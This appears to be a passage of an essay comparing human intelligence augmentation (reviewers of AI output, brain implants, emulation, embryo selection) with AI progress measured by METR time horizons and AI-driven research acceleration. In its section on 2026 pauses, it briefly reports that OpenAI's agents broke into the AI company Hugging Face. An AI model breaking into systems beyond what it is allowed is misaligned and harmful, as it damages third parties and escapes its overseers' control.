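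*Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* similarly distinguishes end-to-end support, where the AI produces a solution and the user works backwards to check it, from process-oriented support, where the AI helps the user through each difficulty until they solve the problem. Process-oriented support suits people who are new to a task, have complicated choices to make, or want to learn. End-to-end support is better for a task like renaming four hundred files.

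Beginners have the most to gain from questioning an AI, but they are often the worst at it. In one study that the same paper describes, students used AI to find errors in machine-learning code. Those who already understood the problem asked specific questions and did well, while the others asked vague questions and got answers that led them in unproductive directions. A tutoring version can ask the questions for them, but a pupil who only wants to finish her homework can usually switch to the plain chatbot.

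### The shrinking human share

As a model improves, the person checking its work has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to spoil. Let *a* be the share of cases that the machine gets right, *c* the share of its mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that she wrongly changes. Together they get right

*a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *wa*

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 per cent of a machine's mistakes and wrongly changes 5 per cent of its correct answers. If the machine is right 73 per cent of the time, the pair is right 80 per cent of the time, so her checking is well worth having. If the machine improves to 90 per cent, the pair gets 89.5 per cent, slightly less than the machine alone. At 99 per cent, the pair gets only 94.5 per cent, so her checking does much more harm than good, even though her skill hasn't changed.

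Her checking helps only while *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *w*), which in this example is 89 per cent. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, a reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of its mistakes improves on it only if she spoils no more than 1 in 248 of its correct answers. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe this situation in chess, where a person can become an "asymmetric error channel". If relying on the machine also weakens her skill, *c* falls as *a* rises, and her checking stops helping at a lower value of *a*.

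The formula counts all mistakes equally, but a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth keeping if she catches the mistakes that would kill someone. The formula also assumes that the reviewer and the machine do the same job. In chess, people moved from choosing moves to choosing between engines, and then programs began to do that too. But the goal was always to win, so nobody had to choose it. Most work leaves more for people to decide. Someone has to choose which product to build, and customers may disagree about what would make it good.

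Shulman predicted that people working with AI would contribute almost nothing within weeks or months of AGI. In chess, the human contribution took much longer to decline. Human-computer teams were still winning in 2008, eleven years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and Edwards could still find a winning idea that engines had missed in 2017. But chess engines improved mainly because people kept working on them, while Shulman was writing about AI that could speed up its own development. Chess is therefore better evidence that the human contribution will decline than of how fast it will decline.

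An employer can record every answer a reviewer changes and check later whether she or the machine was right. This shows whether she corrects more errors than she introduces. The employer could then send her the kinds of cases where the machine is only 70 per cent accurate and accept its answers where it is 99 per cent accurate, apart from a random sample. She would work out the sampled cases herself before seeing the machine's answers, which would keep her in practice and show whether the machine was still as accurate as believed.

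## What brain implants and brain emulation can do

Someone correcting a machine's answers has to read them on a screen and type or speak the corrections. A brain-computer interface could in principle replace the screen and keyboard, and some supporters hope a faster connection would help people keep up with AI. So far, companies and universities have mostly used implants to help people who can't move or speak.

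### How an implant reads the brain

When a neuron fires, it gives off a small electrical pulse, or spike, that a nearby electrode can pick up. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024. Vance's *The Merge* describes how a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull so that a robot could sew fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.

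Software called a decoder then has to learn what the spikes mean. Suppose one neuron fires 20 times a second when a patient tries to move her hand right and 5 times when she tries to move it left. If it is firing 18 times a second, she is probably trying to move right. One neuron is unreliable, but a decoder that combines signals from hundreds of them can steer a cursor.

Speech decoding works in a similar way. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) explains how Neuralink's implant records from brain areas that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords. The decoder turns these signals into speech sounds and then into words. Kenneth Shock, a patient with ALS (a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles), trained the decoder by saying sentences aloud, then mouthing them, and finally only imagining them.

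A speech implant produces sentences that a patient has already thought of and is trying to say. This makes an enormous difference to someone who can't speak, but it doesn't help her decide what to say.

### Results in people with paralysis

Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second by having people click on squares in a grid. Picking one square out of 900, for example, counts as log₂ 900, or 9.8 bits. In October 2026 Neuralink reported a record of 11.32 bits per second, which on such a grid would be about 69 correct clicks a minute. Able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second, according to company figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). In 2017 the best of three patients in a Stanford study reached 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. Łysoń (2026) warns against freely comparing the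 new record with other laboratories' results in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*.

Performance doesn't rise in proportion to the number of electrodes. Most of the threads in Arbaugh's brain slipped out of place, but he still reached 9.51 bits per second with only 15 per cent of his electrodes working, or about 150 of 1,024, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. Better decoders can make up for many missing electrodes, at least for moving a cursor.

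Academic groups have published the most careful results on text and speech. In a trial by BrainGate, a group of American universities and hospitals, two patients typed by trying to move their fingers. Each key corresponds to stretching, pressing or curling a particular finger, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type*. The faster patient typed 110 characters a minute, or about 22 words, and got 1.6 per cent of the words wrong. The other, who has ALS, typed 47 characters a minute.

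Casey Harrell, who also has ALS, has used a speech implant from the University of California, Davis almost every day for nearly two years. Harrell and Card explain, in a post Harrell wrote partly with the implant, that it records from four small arrays of electrodes in his motor cortex. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, writes that the researchers reported 99 per cent accuracy over two years of independent use. Harrell can now work full time, which is better evidence of the device's usefulness than a speed record.

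Neuralink claims 75 words a minute for its speech prototype, but El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) notes that the result has no scientific or regulatory certification. In 2023, researchers in San Francisco had already reported a patient who reached 78 words a minute, though about a quarter of the words were wrong. Speed is hard to judge without an error rate, because a decoder can trade accuracy for speed.

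By November 2026, Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants, up from 21 in January. The US Food and Drug Administration had just approved the company's first pivotal trial, a more advanced test of safety and usefulness, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026).

Synchron, a competitor, places its device inside a blood vessel. This avoids open brain surgery but picks up signals from fewer neurons. The device has 16 electrodes, and ten people received it in the company's first two trials. Another competitor, Paradromics, says its device is 100 to 200 times as fast as Synchron's, which would put Synchron's at 1 or 2 bits per second.

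Paradromics claims that its device can transmit more than 200 bits per second, based on a test in sheep. The company played tones to the sheep and measured how well software could identify the tones from the animals' neural activity. The test shows that the device can collect a lot of information, but a person would have to produce 200 bits of intended output every second to use it at that speed.

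### Writing to the brain

An electrode can also pass a current that makes nearby neurons fire. This works best for the senses, because scientists know roughly which neurons do what. A cochlear implant stimulates different parts of the inner ear to produce different pitches, and more than a million people have received one. Neuralink is developing an implant called Blindsight for people with impaired vision. In 2021 its engineers described a chip that could record from and stimulate neurons through 1,024 electrodes, so the main obstacle is knowing what signals to send.

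Nobody has a comparable map for ideas. To give someone an understanding of a proof, an engineer would need to know which neurons should fire and in what order, and this probably differs between brains. The *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* says the fundamental problem with connecting brains to computers is that programmers don't know how to write code that gives neurons useful help.

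Work on memory comes closest to an exception. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that helps form memories. They recorded the patterns of brain activity that appeared when a patient remembered an image correctly, then stimulated the region with a similar pattern. The patients' memory for images improved by about a third. The study was small and tested recall rather than reasoning, in people who often have memory problems.

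No published trial has shown that an implant makes a healthy person better at reasoning. The trials described here did not test this, because their participants had serious illnesses or injuries and the trials aimed to restore abilities they had lost. Contrary Research reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved consistently safe.

One of Neuralink's patients can now use his implant to give orders to Grok, an AI agent, according to CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026). This greatly raises his assisted ability, but a healthy person can get the same help by talking to a phone. Brain activity can also be read without surgery. Meta trained a system that uses magnetic signals measured outside the head to decode what nine volunteers were typing. The volunteers could already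 type, so the system gave them no new ability.

### Whether bandwidth limits thought

The usual argument for giving healthy people implants is that the brain takes in far more than it can send out. Social Capital, an investment firm, estimates the input at about a billion bits per second and the output at about 10, and compares this to having fibre-optic internet but replying through a dial-up modem. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that implants would reach 100 and then 1,000 bits per second. He thought they might reach a million within five years, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. Reaching a million from the 2026 record would take an 88,000-fold increase in about three years.

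For now, the fastest implants are slower than ordinary speech. The figures in the table's last column are based on five letters per word and one bit per letter. The one-bit figure is a common estimate for English, in which many letters are easy to guess from the ones before.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | about 150 | 12.5 |
| Neuralink's speech prototype | 75 | 6.3 |
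| Ordinary typing | about 50 | 4.2 |
| Neuralink's typing by imagined finger movements | up to 40 | 3.3 |
| Harrell's speech implant, as reported in 2024 | 32 | 2.7 |
| BrainGate's typing | 22 | 1.8 |

Thinking limits how much people get done more than output speed does. Dictation is about three times as fast as typing, but switching to it doesn't triple the work a person finishes. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute could dictate a 900-word essay in six minutes, but almost nobody can write a good one that fast, because they have to work out what they think.

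This fits Shulman's view, in his comment on *We have to Upgrade*, that thinking speed is the limit. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister later gathered evidence for something similar in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They estimated that people handle about 10 bits per second in many different tasks, including some that need almost no output. For example, an expert who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first memorises it, which takes her about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits, and her rate is 12 bits per second. She can see the whole cube easily and doesn't have to say anything, so neither seeing nor speaking is slowing her down.

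Social Capital's own figures have the same difficulty, since it includes thinking among the things people do at 10 bits per second. If that is right, a faster connection would be idle most of the time, because people don't think fast enough to use it fully.

This evidence doesn't rule out every benefit. The brain does much of its unconscious work in parallel, and some thoughts are hard to put into words. An architect might picture a staircase in a second and need twenty minutes to draw it, so an implant that could read the picture would save her time. But she might still need a month to decide what sort of building she wanted.

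Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, models how a limit inside the brain would affect someone using a very powerful machine. The brain has capacity Φ and the machine has capacity ΔΦ′, and their total, Φ + ΔΦ′, can grow without limit as the machine improves. But Kitamura assumes that a decision is a person's own only if her brain does the processing that settles it, and her brain can't exchange more information with the machine than Φ allows. However large ΔΦ′ becomes, the decisions she can make for herself therefore stay within a limit set by Φ. The model rests on assumptions and proves nothing about actual implants, but it gives a clear reason why adding a machine to a person might leave her with a shrinking share of the decisions.

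### Linking parts of a brain, or two brains

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen accepts that connecting a brain to a computer may add little, and suggests connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue. The neurons on both sides would already be able to learn from each other's signals, so programmers would not have to work out which signals to send.

One version would link distant regions of the same brain. White matter, the long-range wiring between regions, makes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that long-range communication matters for intelligence. The body also needs a lot of resources to maintain white matter. Metal wires and optical fibres were not available to evolution, so it could not have produced this kind of link. This helps answer an objection that Benson-Tilsen calls Algernon's law: if a simple change improved brains without drawbacks, evolution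 would probably have made it already.

He thinks that a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million connections, and that current implants provide fewer than 10,000. The devices described here are still below 10,000. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and PC Gamer's *A new brain-computer interface from the co-founder of Neuralink* reports a competing device with 4,096. McGill's *2026 Annual Report* reports that Neuralink plans to have more than 25,000 channels by 2028, which is about a fortieth of a million.

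The figure of a million extra connections is much less certain, because Benson-Tilsen doesn't show how he got it. One optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the main bundle joining the two halves of the brain has about 200 million. That many extra connections would be substantial but not enormous, and nobody knows whether an adult brain could learn to use them.

Electrodes also kill neurons. Benson-Tilsen says current ones kill more than they record from. If a million electrodes killed ten neurons each, the loss would be a tiny part of the brain's 86 billion, but it would be concentrated in regions surgeons chose because they matter for thinking. Electrodes also wouldn't reproduce the regulating signals that natural connections carry in both directions.

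By his rough guess, linking two people might take a hundredth as many connections, or about 10,000. Existing experiments are much simpler. In 2019 Linxing Jiang and colleagues connected groups of three people without surgery to play a game like Tetris. Two people in each group could see the screen and sent the third a yes or no about whether to rotate a block. The groups got it right about 81 per cent of the time, and speaking would have worked better. A faster link could let people exchange half-formed ideas, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that this would make two good philosophers much better at the hardest problems.

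### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

To emulate a brain, scientists would scan it in enough detail to record its structure, build a model of how its parts behave, and run the model on a computer.

Scanning is the step that has advanced most clearly. Researchers preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. The same year, another group published a scan of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so a scan at the same detail would need about 1.7 million petabytes. Slicing destroys the brain, so present methods could only emulate someone who had died.

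A wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. Scientists mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and forty years later they still haven't completely emulated the worm. Philip Shiu and colleagues had more success in 2024 with a simplified model of the fly's brain. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. But the model treated all neurons as electrically alike, and it couldn't learn. In 2025 the MICrONS project combined the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with recordings from about 75,000 of its neurons, which should help researchers connect structure to behaviour.

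Benson-Tilsen thinks modelling is harder than the short experiments suggest. Scientists know something about what happens in a neuron within a second, but much less about processes that take more than five seconds. He considers these slower processes essential to thinking. An emulation without them might recognise a face but be unable to follow an argument.

Running the model may be the easiest step, depending on how much detail it needs. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain with simple model neurons would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second, which the fastest supercomputers can now do. Including detailed electrical behaviour raises the figure to 10²², several thousand times more than those machines can do. In 2025 a team using the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku simulated a mouse's cortex with nearly ten million fairly detailed neurons, and each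 second of brain activity took about half a minute to simulate. The team built the model from general data about mice, so it was not an emulation of any particular mouse.

### Why emulation is hard to classify

Even if all three steps worked for the small-town doctor, calling the result augmentation would assume that the emulation was still her. It would remember her patients and probably insist that it was her, but it would also be software. Running at a hundred times normal speed, it could do a century of study in a year. A hospital could run a thousand copies for a week and then delete them, and an engineer could change how the copies thought and keep whichever version worked best. AI has these same advantages over people, and the doctor's life would not have prepared her for them.

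The classification matters because some people trust emulation more than AI, expecting an emulated person to have human values. Whether it would have them depends on how accurate the emulation is. The *Overview* points out that the deep brain structures that shape a person's values are more varied than the cortex, and so harder to model. Researchers might fill the gaps with whatever made the emulation work. The resulting emulation could diagnose fevers exactly as the doctor did but not care whether the patient recovered.

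## Which is moving faster, augmentation or AI

Nobody can say when the first brain will be emulated, while AI companies release new models every few months. Other forms of augmentation are harder to compare with AI because IQ points and AI benchmark scores have no common unit. Choosing an embryo might add four IQ points, for example, but that gain can't be measured against a new model's four-point gain on a test.

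Each scale is also unreliable on its own. IQ is only a ranking, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no proper scale either. Unlike degrees Celsius, benchmark points don't mark equal steps, so a ten-point gain may reflect a large improvement or a minor one.

We can still compare how long augmentation and AI take to reach a given ability, how much another copy of that ability costs, and whether each gain speeds up the next.

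### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizons come closest to measuring a stated ability. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it then fits a curve relating the success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, though the model might finish one in five minutes.

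*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons of successive models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4, from March 2023, reached 4 minutes, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that METR's test tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

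METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week. The increase from 4 minutes to 40 hours is 600-fold, or about nine doublings in three and a half years.

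Estimates of the horizon's doubling time differ. METR (2026) gave about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 89 days for the period since 2024, and Faisal reports 3.6 months from the latest update. In a year, the horizon grows about 3-fold with a doubling time of seven months, 10-fold with 3.6 months, and 17-fold with 89 days.

The time horizons are less certain than the trend. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and in January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more allowance for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large equals about four months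 of progress at the current pace, so it matters little when comparing AI with augmentation methods that take decades.

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score all of them, that none involves other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. He also thinks METR timed too few people and that the sample was biased.

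AI companies have started to publish figures from real work, and these are much lower than estimates based on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI reaches 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, even though the OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests. The gap exists partly because METR times generally skilled programmers, and someone who knows a particular program well may be up to ten times as fast. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied.

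OpenAI's agents improved quickly at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that their success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, so the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March. The mix of tasks may have changed, because researchers hand over different work as the agents improve.

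The agents' results also varied by task, with a success rate of 79 per cent at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The models did poorly on the tasks in METR's November update that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Benson-Tilsen wants augmented people for philosophical problems in particular, so a forecast based on coding may be wrong about when AI will gain the ability he cares about.

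### Combining many tests into one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research group Epoch AI, combines benchmark results so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, close to METR's trend.

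This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both measures favour tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI checked several measures for faster progress and found it mainly in programming and mathematics. Companies can train models on such problems by automatically rewarding correct answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

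Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold that Anthropic has set itself, which is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) In August 2026 Anthropic said that its research was much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". For a few months this statement was the best evidence that AI was not yet feeding back strongly into its own development.

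It has not held up well. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version of Anthropic's report expressed less certainty, and that METR used its figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

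METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published their main findings on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article. METR estimates that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

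Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, so some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration may have come from catching up with its rivals.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

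The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's employees told METR the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That figure deserves little weight because the developers in METR's early 2025 trial also believed that AI had sped them up, when it had slowed them down.

Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing it might show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months. It added that its view of the bottlenecks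 had changed several times as it learned more, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Most of the speedup at Anthropic came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. Researchers at OpenAI also still credit people with most of the key ideas behind the latest models. AI has greatly increased these researchers' assisted ability, so the fastest-spreading form of augmentation is also speeding up AI development.

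### The two side by side

AI and augmentation differ most in how easily they can be copied. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, and the Russian article reports that agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. If both figures describe a typical researcher, eight hours of work from another agent costs a little over $400, and the agent can start immediately. Nobody can copy an able person. Parents can pay for a better chance of having an able child, but every family needs its own IVF cycle and every child needs her own education.

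| Form | Lead time | Likely gain | Ease of spread | Effect on further gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra schooling | A year or more per pupil | About 0.4 to 2 IQ points per year of education in adults | Slow, since every pupil needs teaching | Slight |
| AI assistants and tutors | None | Often large in assisted ability; unaided ability may rise or fall | As easy as other software | Strong, but mainly through faster AI research |
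| Embryo selection | About 23 years | 3 to 7 IQ points | One IVF cycle per family | One round per generation |
| Stronger genetic methods | Time to develop them, plus about 23 years | 20 to 50 IQ points on paper | One child at a time | Possibly strong, but one round per generation |
| Gene editing in adults | Unknown | None shown; 30 to 45 IQ points as an optimistic ceiling | One patient at a time | Possibly strong, without the wait for a new generation |
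| Brain implants | Unknown for healthy people | None shown in reasoning | One operation per person | Slight so far |
| Brain emulation | Unknown | Possibly very large | Copies like software | Strong |
| AI | Months between models | Time horizon doubles in roughly 3 to 7 months | Copies cost only computing time | Perhaps 1.7 times faster progress at Anthropic already |

Only the emulation row resembles the AI row, and nobody has fully emulated even a worm. AI assistants match AI in speed and ease of copying only because they are AI themselves. The methods that raise unaided ability spread one person at a time, and the strongest would take about a generation for each round of improvement.

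### A child conceived in 2028

Suppose a couple chooses an embryo in early 2028. Their daughter is born before the end of the year, finishes university on time, and begins research at about 23, in 2051. She would be a beginner then, and the selection would have added only about four IQ points on average. Still, 2051 is a useful date to compare with AI forecasts.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which publishes regular forecasts, all consider a "superhuman AI researcher" likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down by much (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given only even odds that it would happen before 2029.

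The change came mainly from METR's findings at Anthropic, so the new date rests largely on evidence that the public can't see. Extrapolating time horizons is also difficult. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by the same group (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), concedes that nobody knows how long an AI's time horizon must be for it to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi also takes METR's findings seriously but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

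In late July 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI", a system that passes a short list of tests, including imitating a human in conversation, in August 2028. They expected the "first general AI system", which must also be able to physically assemble a model car, in October 2032. Both forecasts predate METR's report on Anthropic.

The Forecasting Research Institute gets much later dates with a more demanding definition, which requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, its median expert gave 2050, and its median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, gave 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave a median probability of 80 per cent. If the remaining 20 per cent is counted as later dates, the year with even odds is after 2050,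 and the daughter might be ready before AGI. However, the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The delay she would need is 2051 minus the year of the forecast. That is 24 years for the AI Futures Project, 23 and 19 for the two Metaculus questions, 4 for the superforecasters, and 1 for the experts. Averaging these would be a mistake because the forecasters are predicting different machines. An automated AI researcher could change what there is for the daughter to do at 23 even if no robot could assemble a model car.

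Other forms of augmentation would need shorter or longer delays to AI. AI assistants need no delay, and a year of extra teaching that starts in 2027 needs about a year, even on the AI Futures forecast. Stronger genetic methods would need a longer delay than embryo selection. If the first child from a laboratory-made egg is born in 2033, the median forecast cited earlier, she would start research in about 2056, which is 29 years after the AI Futures date and 24 years after the later Metaculus date. This estimate assumes that scientists have already learned to use such eggs for repeated selection.

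McCaleb guessed in 2023 that upgrading adults would take about 15 years. If he was right, AI would have to be delayed for augmentation to arrive in time, by 11 years on the AI Futures forecast and 6 on the later Metaculus one, but no delay would be needed on the institute's. His critics expected substantial enhancement to take 50 to 75 years, which would be too late on every forecast here. Any figure for emulation would be a guess.

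### How AI could speed up augmentation

AI could shorten some of these lead times. The difficult part of gene editing is finding which variants affect the brain, because most known variants are only markers. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, announced in 2025, predicts how a change in a stretch of DNA would alter the activity of nearby genes. Such a tool could help researchers choose which of several neighbouring variants to edit, but finding out how a variant affects intelligence would still require DNA and test results from enough people.

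AI could do a great deal of work in neuroscience. Software traced most of the neurons in the FlyWire map of a fruit fly's brain, but people spent about 33 person-years correcting it. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. At the same rate, correcting a map of it would take about 20 million person-years, so researchers can't map a whole human brain unless machines take over nearly all of this work. Better AI can also improve the decoders in brain implants.

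Tutoring could help soonest. If the gains Harvard physics students made with an AI tutor lasted across a whole education, the daughter might begin research at 20 instead of 23. Nobody has shown that such gains last.

AI can speed up augmentation research, but not the steps that take time in a human body. In Bostrom's estimate for genetic enhancement, AI could shorten every step except the children's growing up. If a method takes five years to research and the child then takes 23 years to grow up, AI that makes the research ten times as fast shortens the total only from 28 years to 23.5.

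Trials in adults have a similar limit. An AI system could design a better electrode in an afternoon, but surgeons would still have to implant it and wait five years to see whether it still worked. AI might find patients sooner, detect side effects earlier and reject bad designs before anyone tested them on a person, but it couldn't shorten the five-year wait. Regulators could save time by approving devices after shorter trials, but this would mean accepting more risk to patients.

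For this reason AI is likely to speed up AI, which developers can test overnight, more than it speeds up biological augmentation.

### What the 2026 pauses add to the time available

AI companies briefly stopped some work in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. In late September it paused training of its most capable models, and it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *AI #196* mentions that OpenAI had released version 6.2 by late November. Even if all of that counted as lost progress, it would come to a few months at most, and the daughter needs 24 years on the AI Futures forecast.

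Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry in September to pace its development. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. METR estimates that in October Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has since asked for a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to thezvi.

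Slowing AI development and pausing it have very different effects on these dates. If a superhuman AI researcher is a year away at the present speed, halving the speed adds one year. To delay it until 2051, companies would have to work at less than a twentieth of the present speed until then. If the later Metaculus date is right, working at about a quarter of the present speed would be enough to delay it until 2051. A modest slowdown would give the daughter time to begin only if the institute's forecasts are right.

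Any agreement to slow down would also need a way to check compliance. OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, and has proposed that companies use this as a shared measure of pace. It might show whether a company had kept to an agreed speed, but the parties would first have to agree on that speed, and the agreement would have to last through about six American presidential terms to reach 2051.

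A long pause in AI development could also slow augmentation if it took away the AI systems that help with genetics and neuroscience. Governments could limit the slowdown by exempting narrow tools such as AlphaGenome, which Yudkowsky and Soares would probably accept. Researchers would still go without whatever help a more general AI might have given, but this would matter little for embryo selection, because most of the delay there is the time the children take to grow up.

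## Whether smarter people would make advanced AI safer

If a generation of augmented people grew up and started work before AGI arrived, some of them would try to make AGI safe, but others would join AI companies and help build it. Augmentation would speed up both kinds of work, so whether it made AGI safer would depend on which it sped up more.

A small model makes this exact. At present rates, suppose that making AGI safe needs another *S* years of work and building it needs another *C* years. Augmentation makes the safety work *a* times as fast and the building work *b* times as fast. Safety comes first only if

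*S*/*a* < *C*/*b*

If safety needs 30 years and AGI needs 20, augmentation that doubles both speeds cuts these to 15 and 10, and AGI still comes first. Safety comes first only if its speedup, *a*, is more than 1.5 times AGI's speedup, *b*. For example, if *a* is 2 and *b* is 1.2, safety takes 15 years and AGI takes nearly 17.

This assumes that the augmented people start work today. If they start after *T* years, only the remaining work speeds up, and the condition becomes

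(*S* − *T*)/*a* < (*C* − *T*)/*b*

If they start after 15 years, safety has 15 years of work left and AGI only five, so *a* has to be more than three times *b*. With the values that were enough before, 2 and 1.2, safety would now be finished after 22.5 years and AGI after about 19. If they start after 20 years or more, AGI already exists and they can't change the order. A child conceived in 2028 would start research too late in this case, whatever her IQ.

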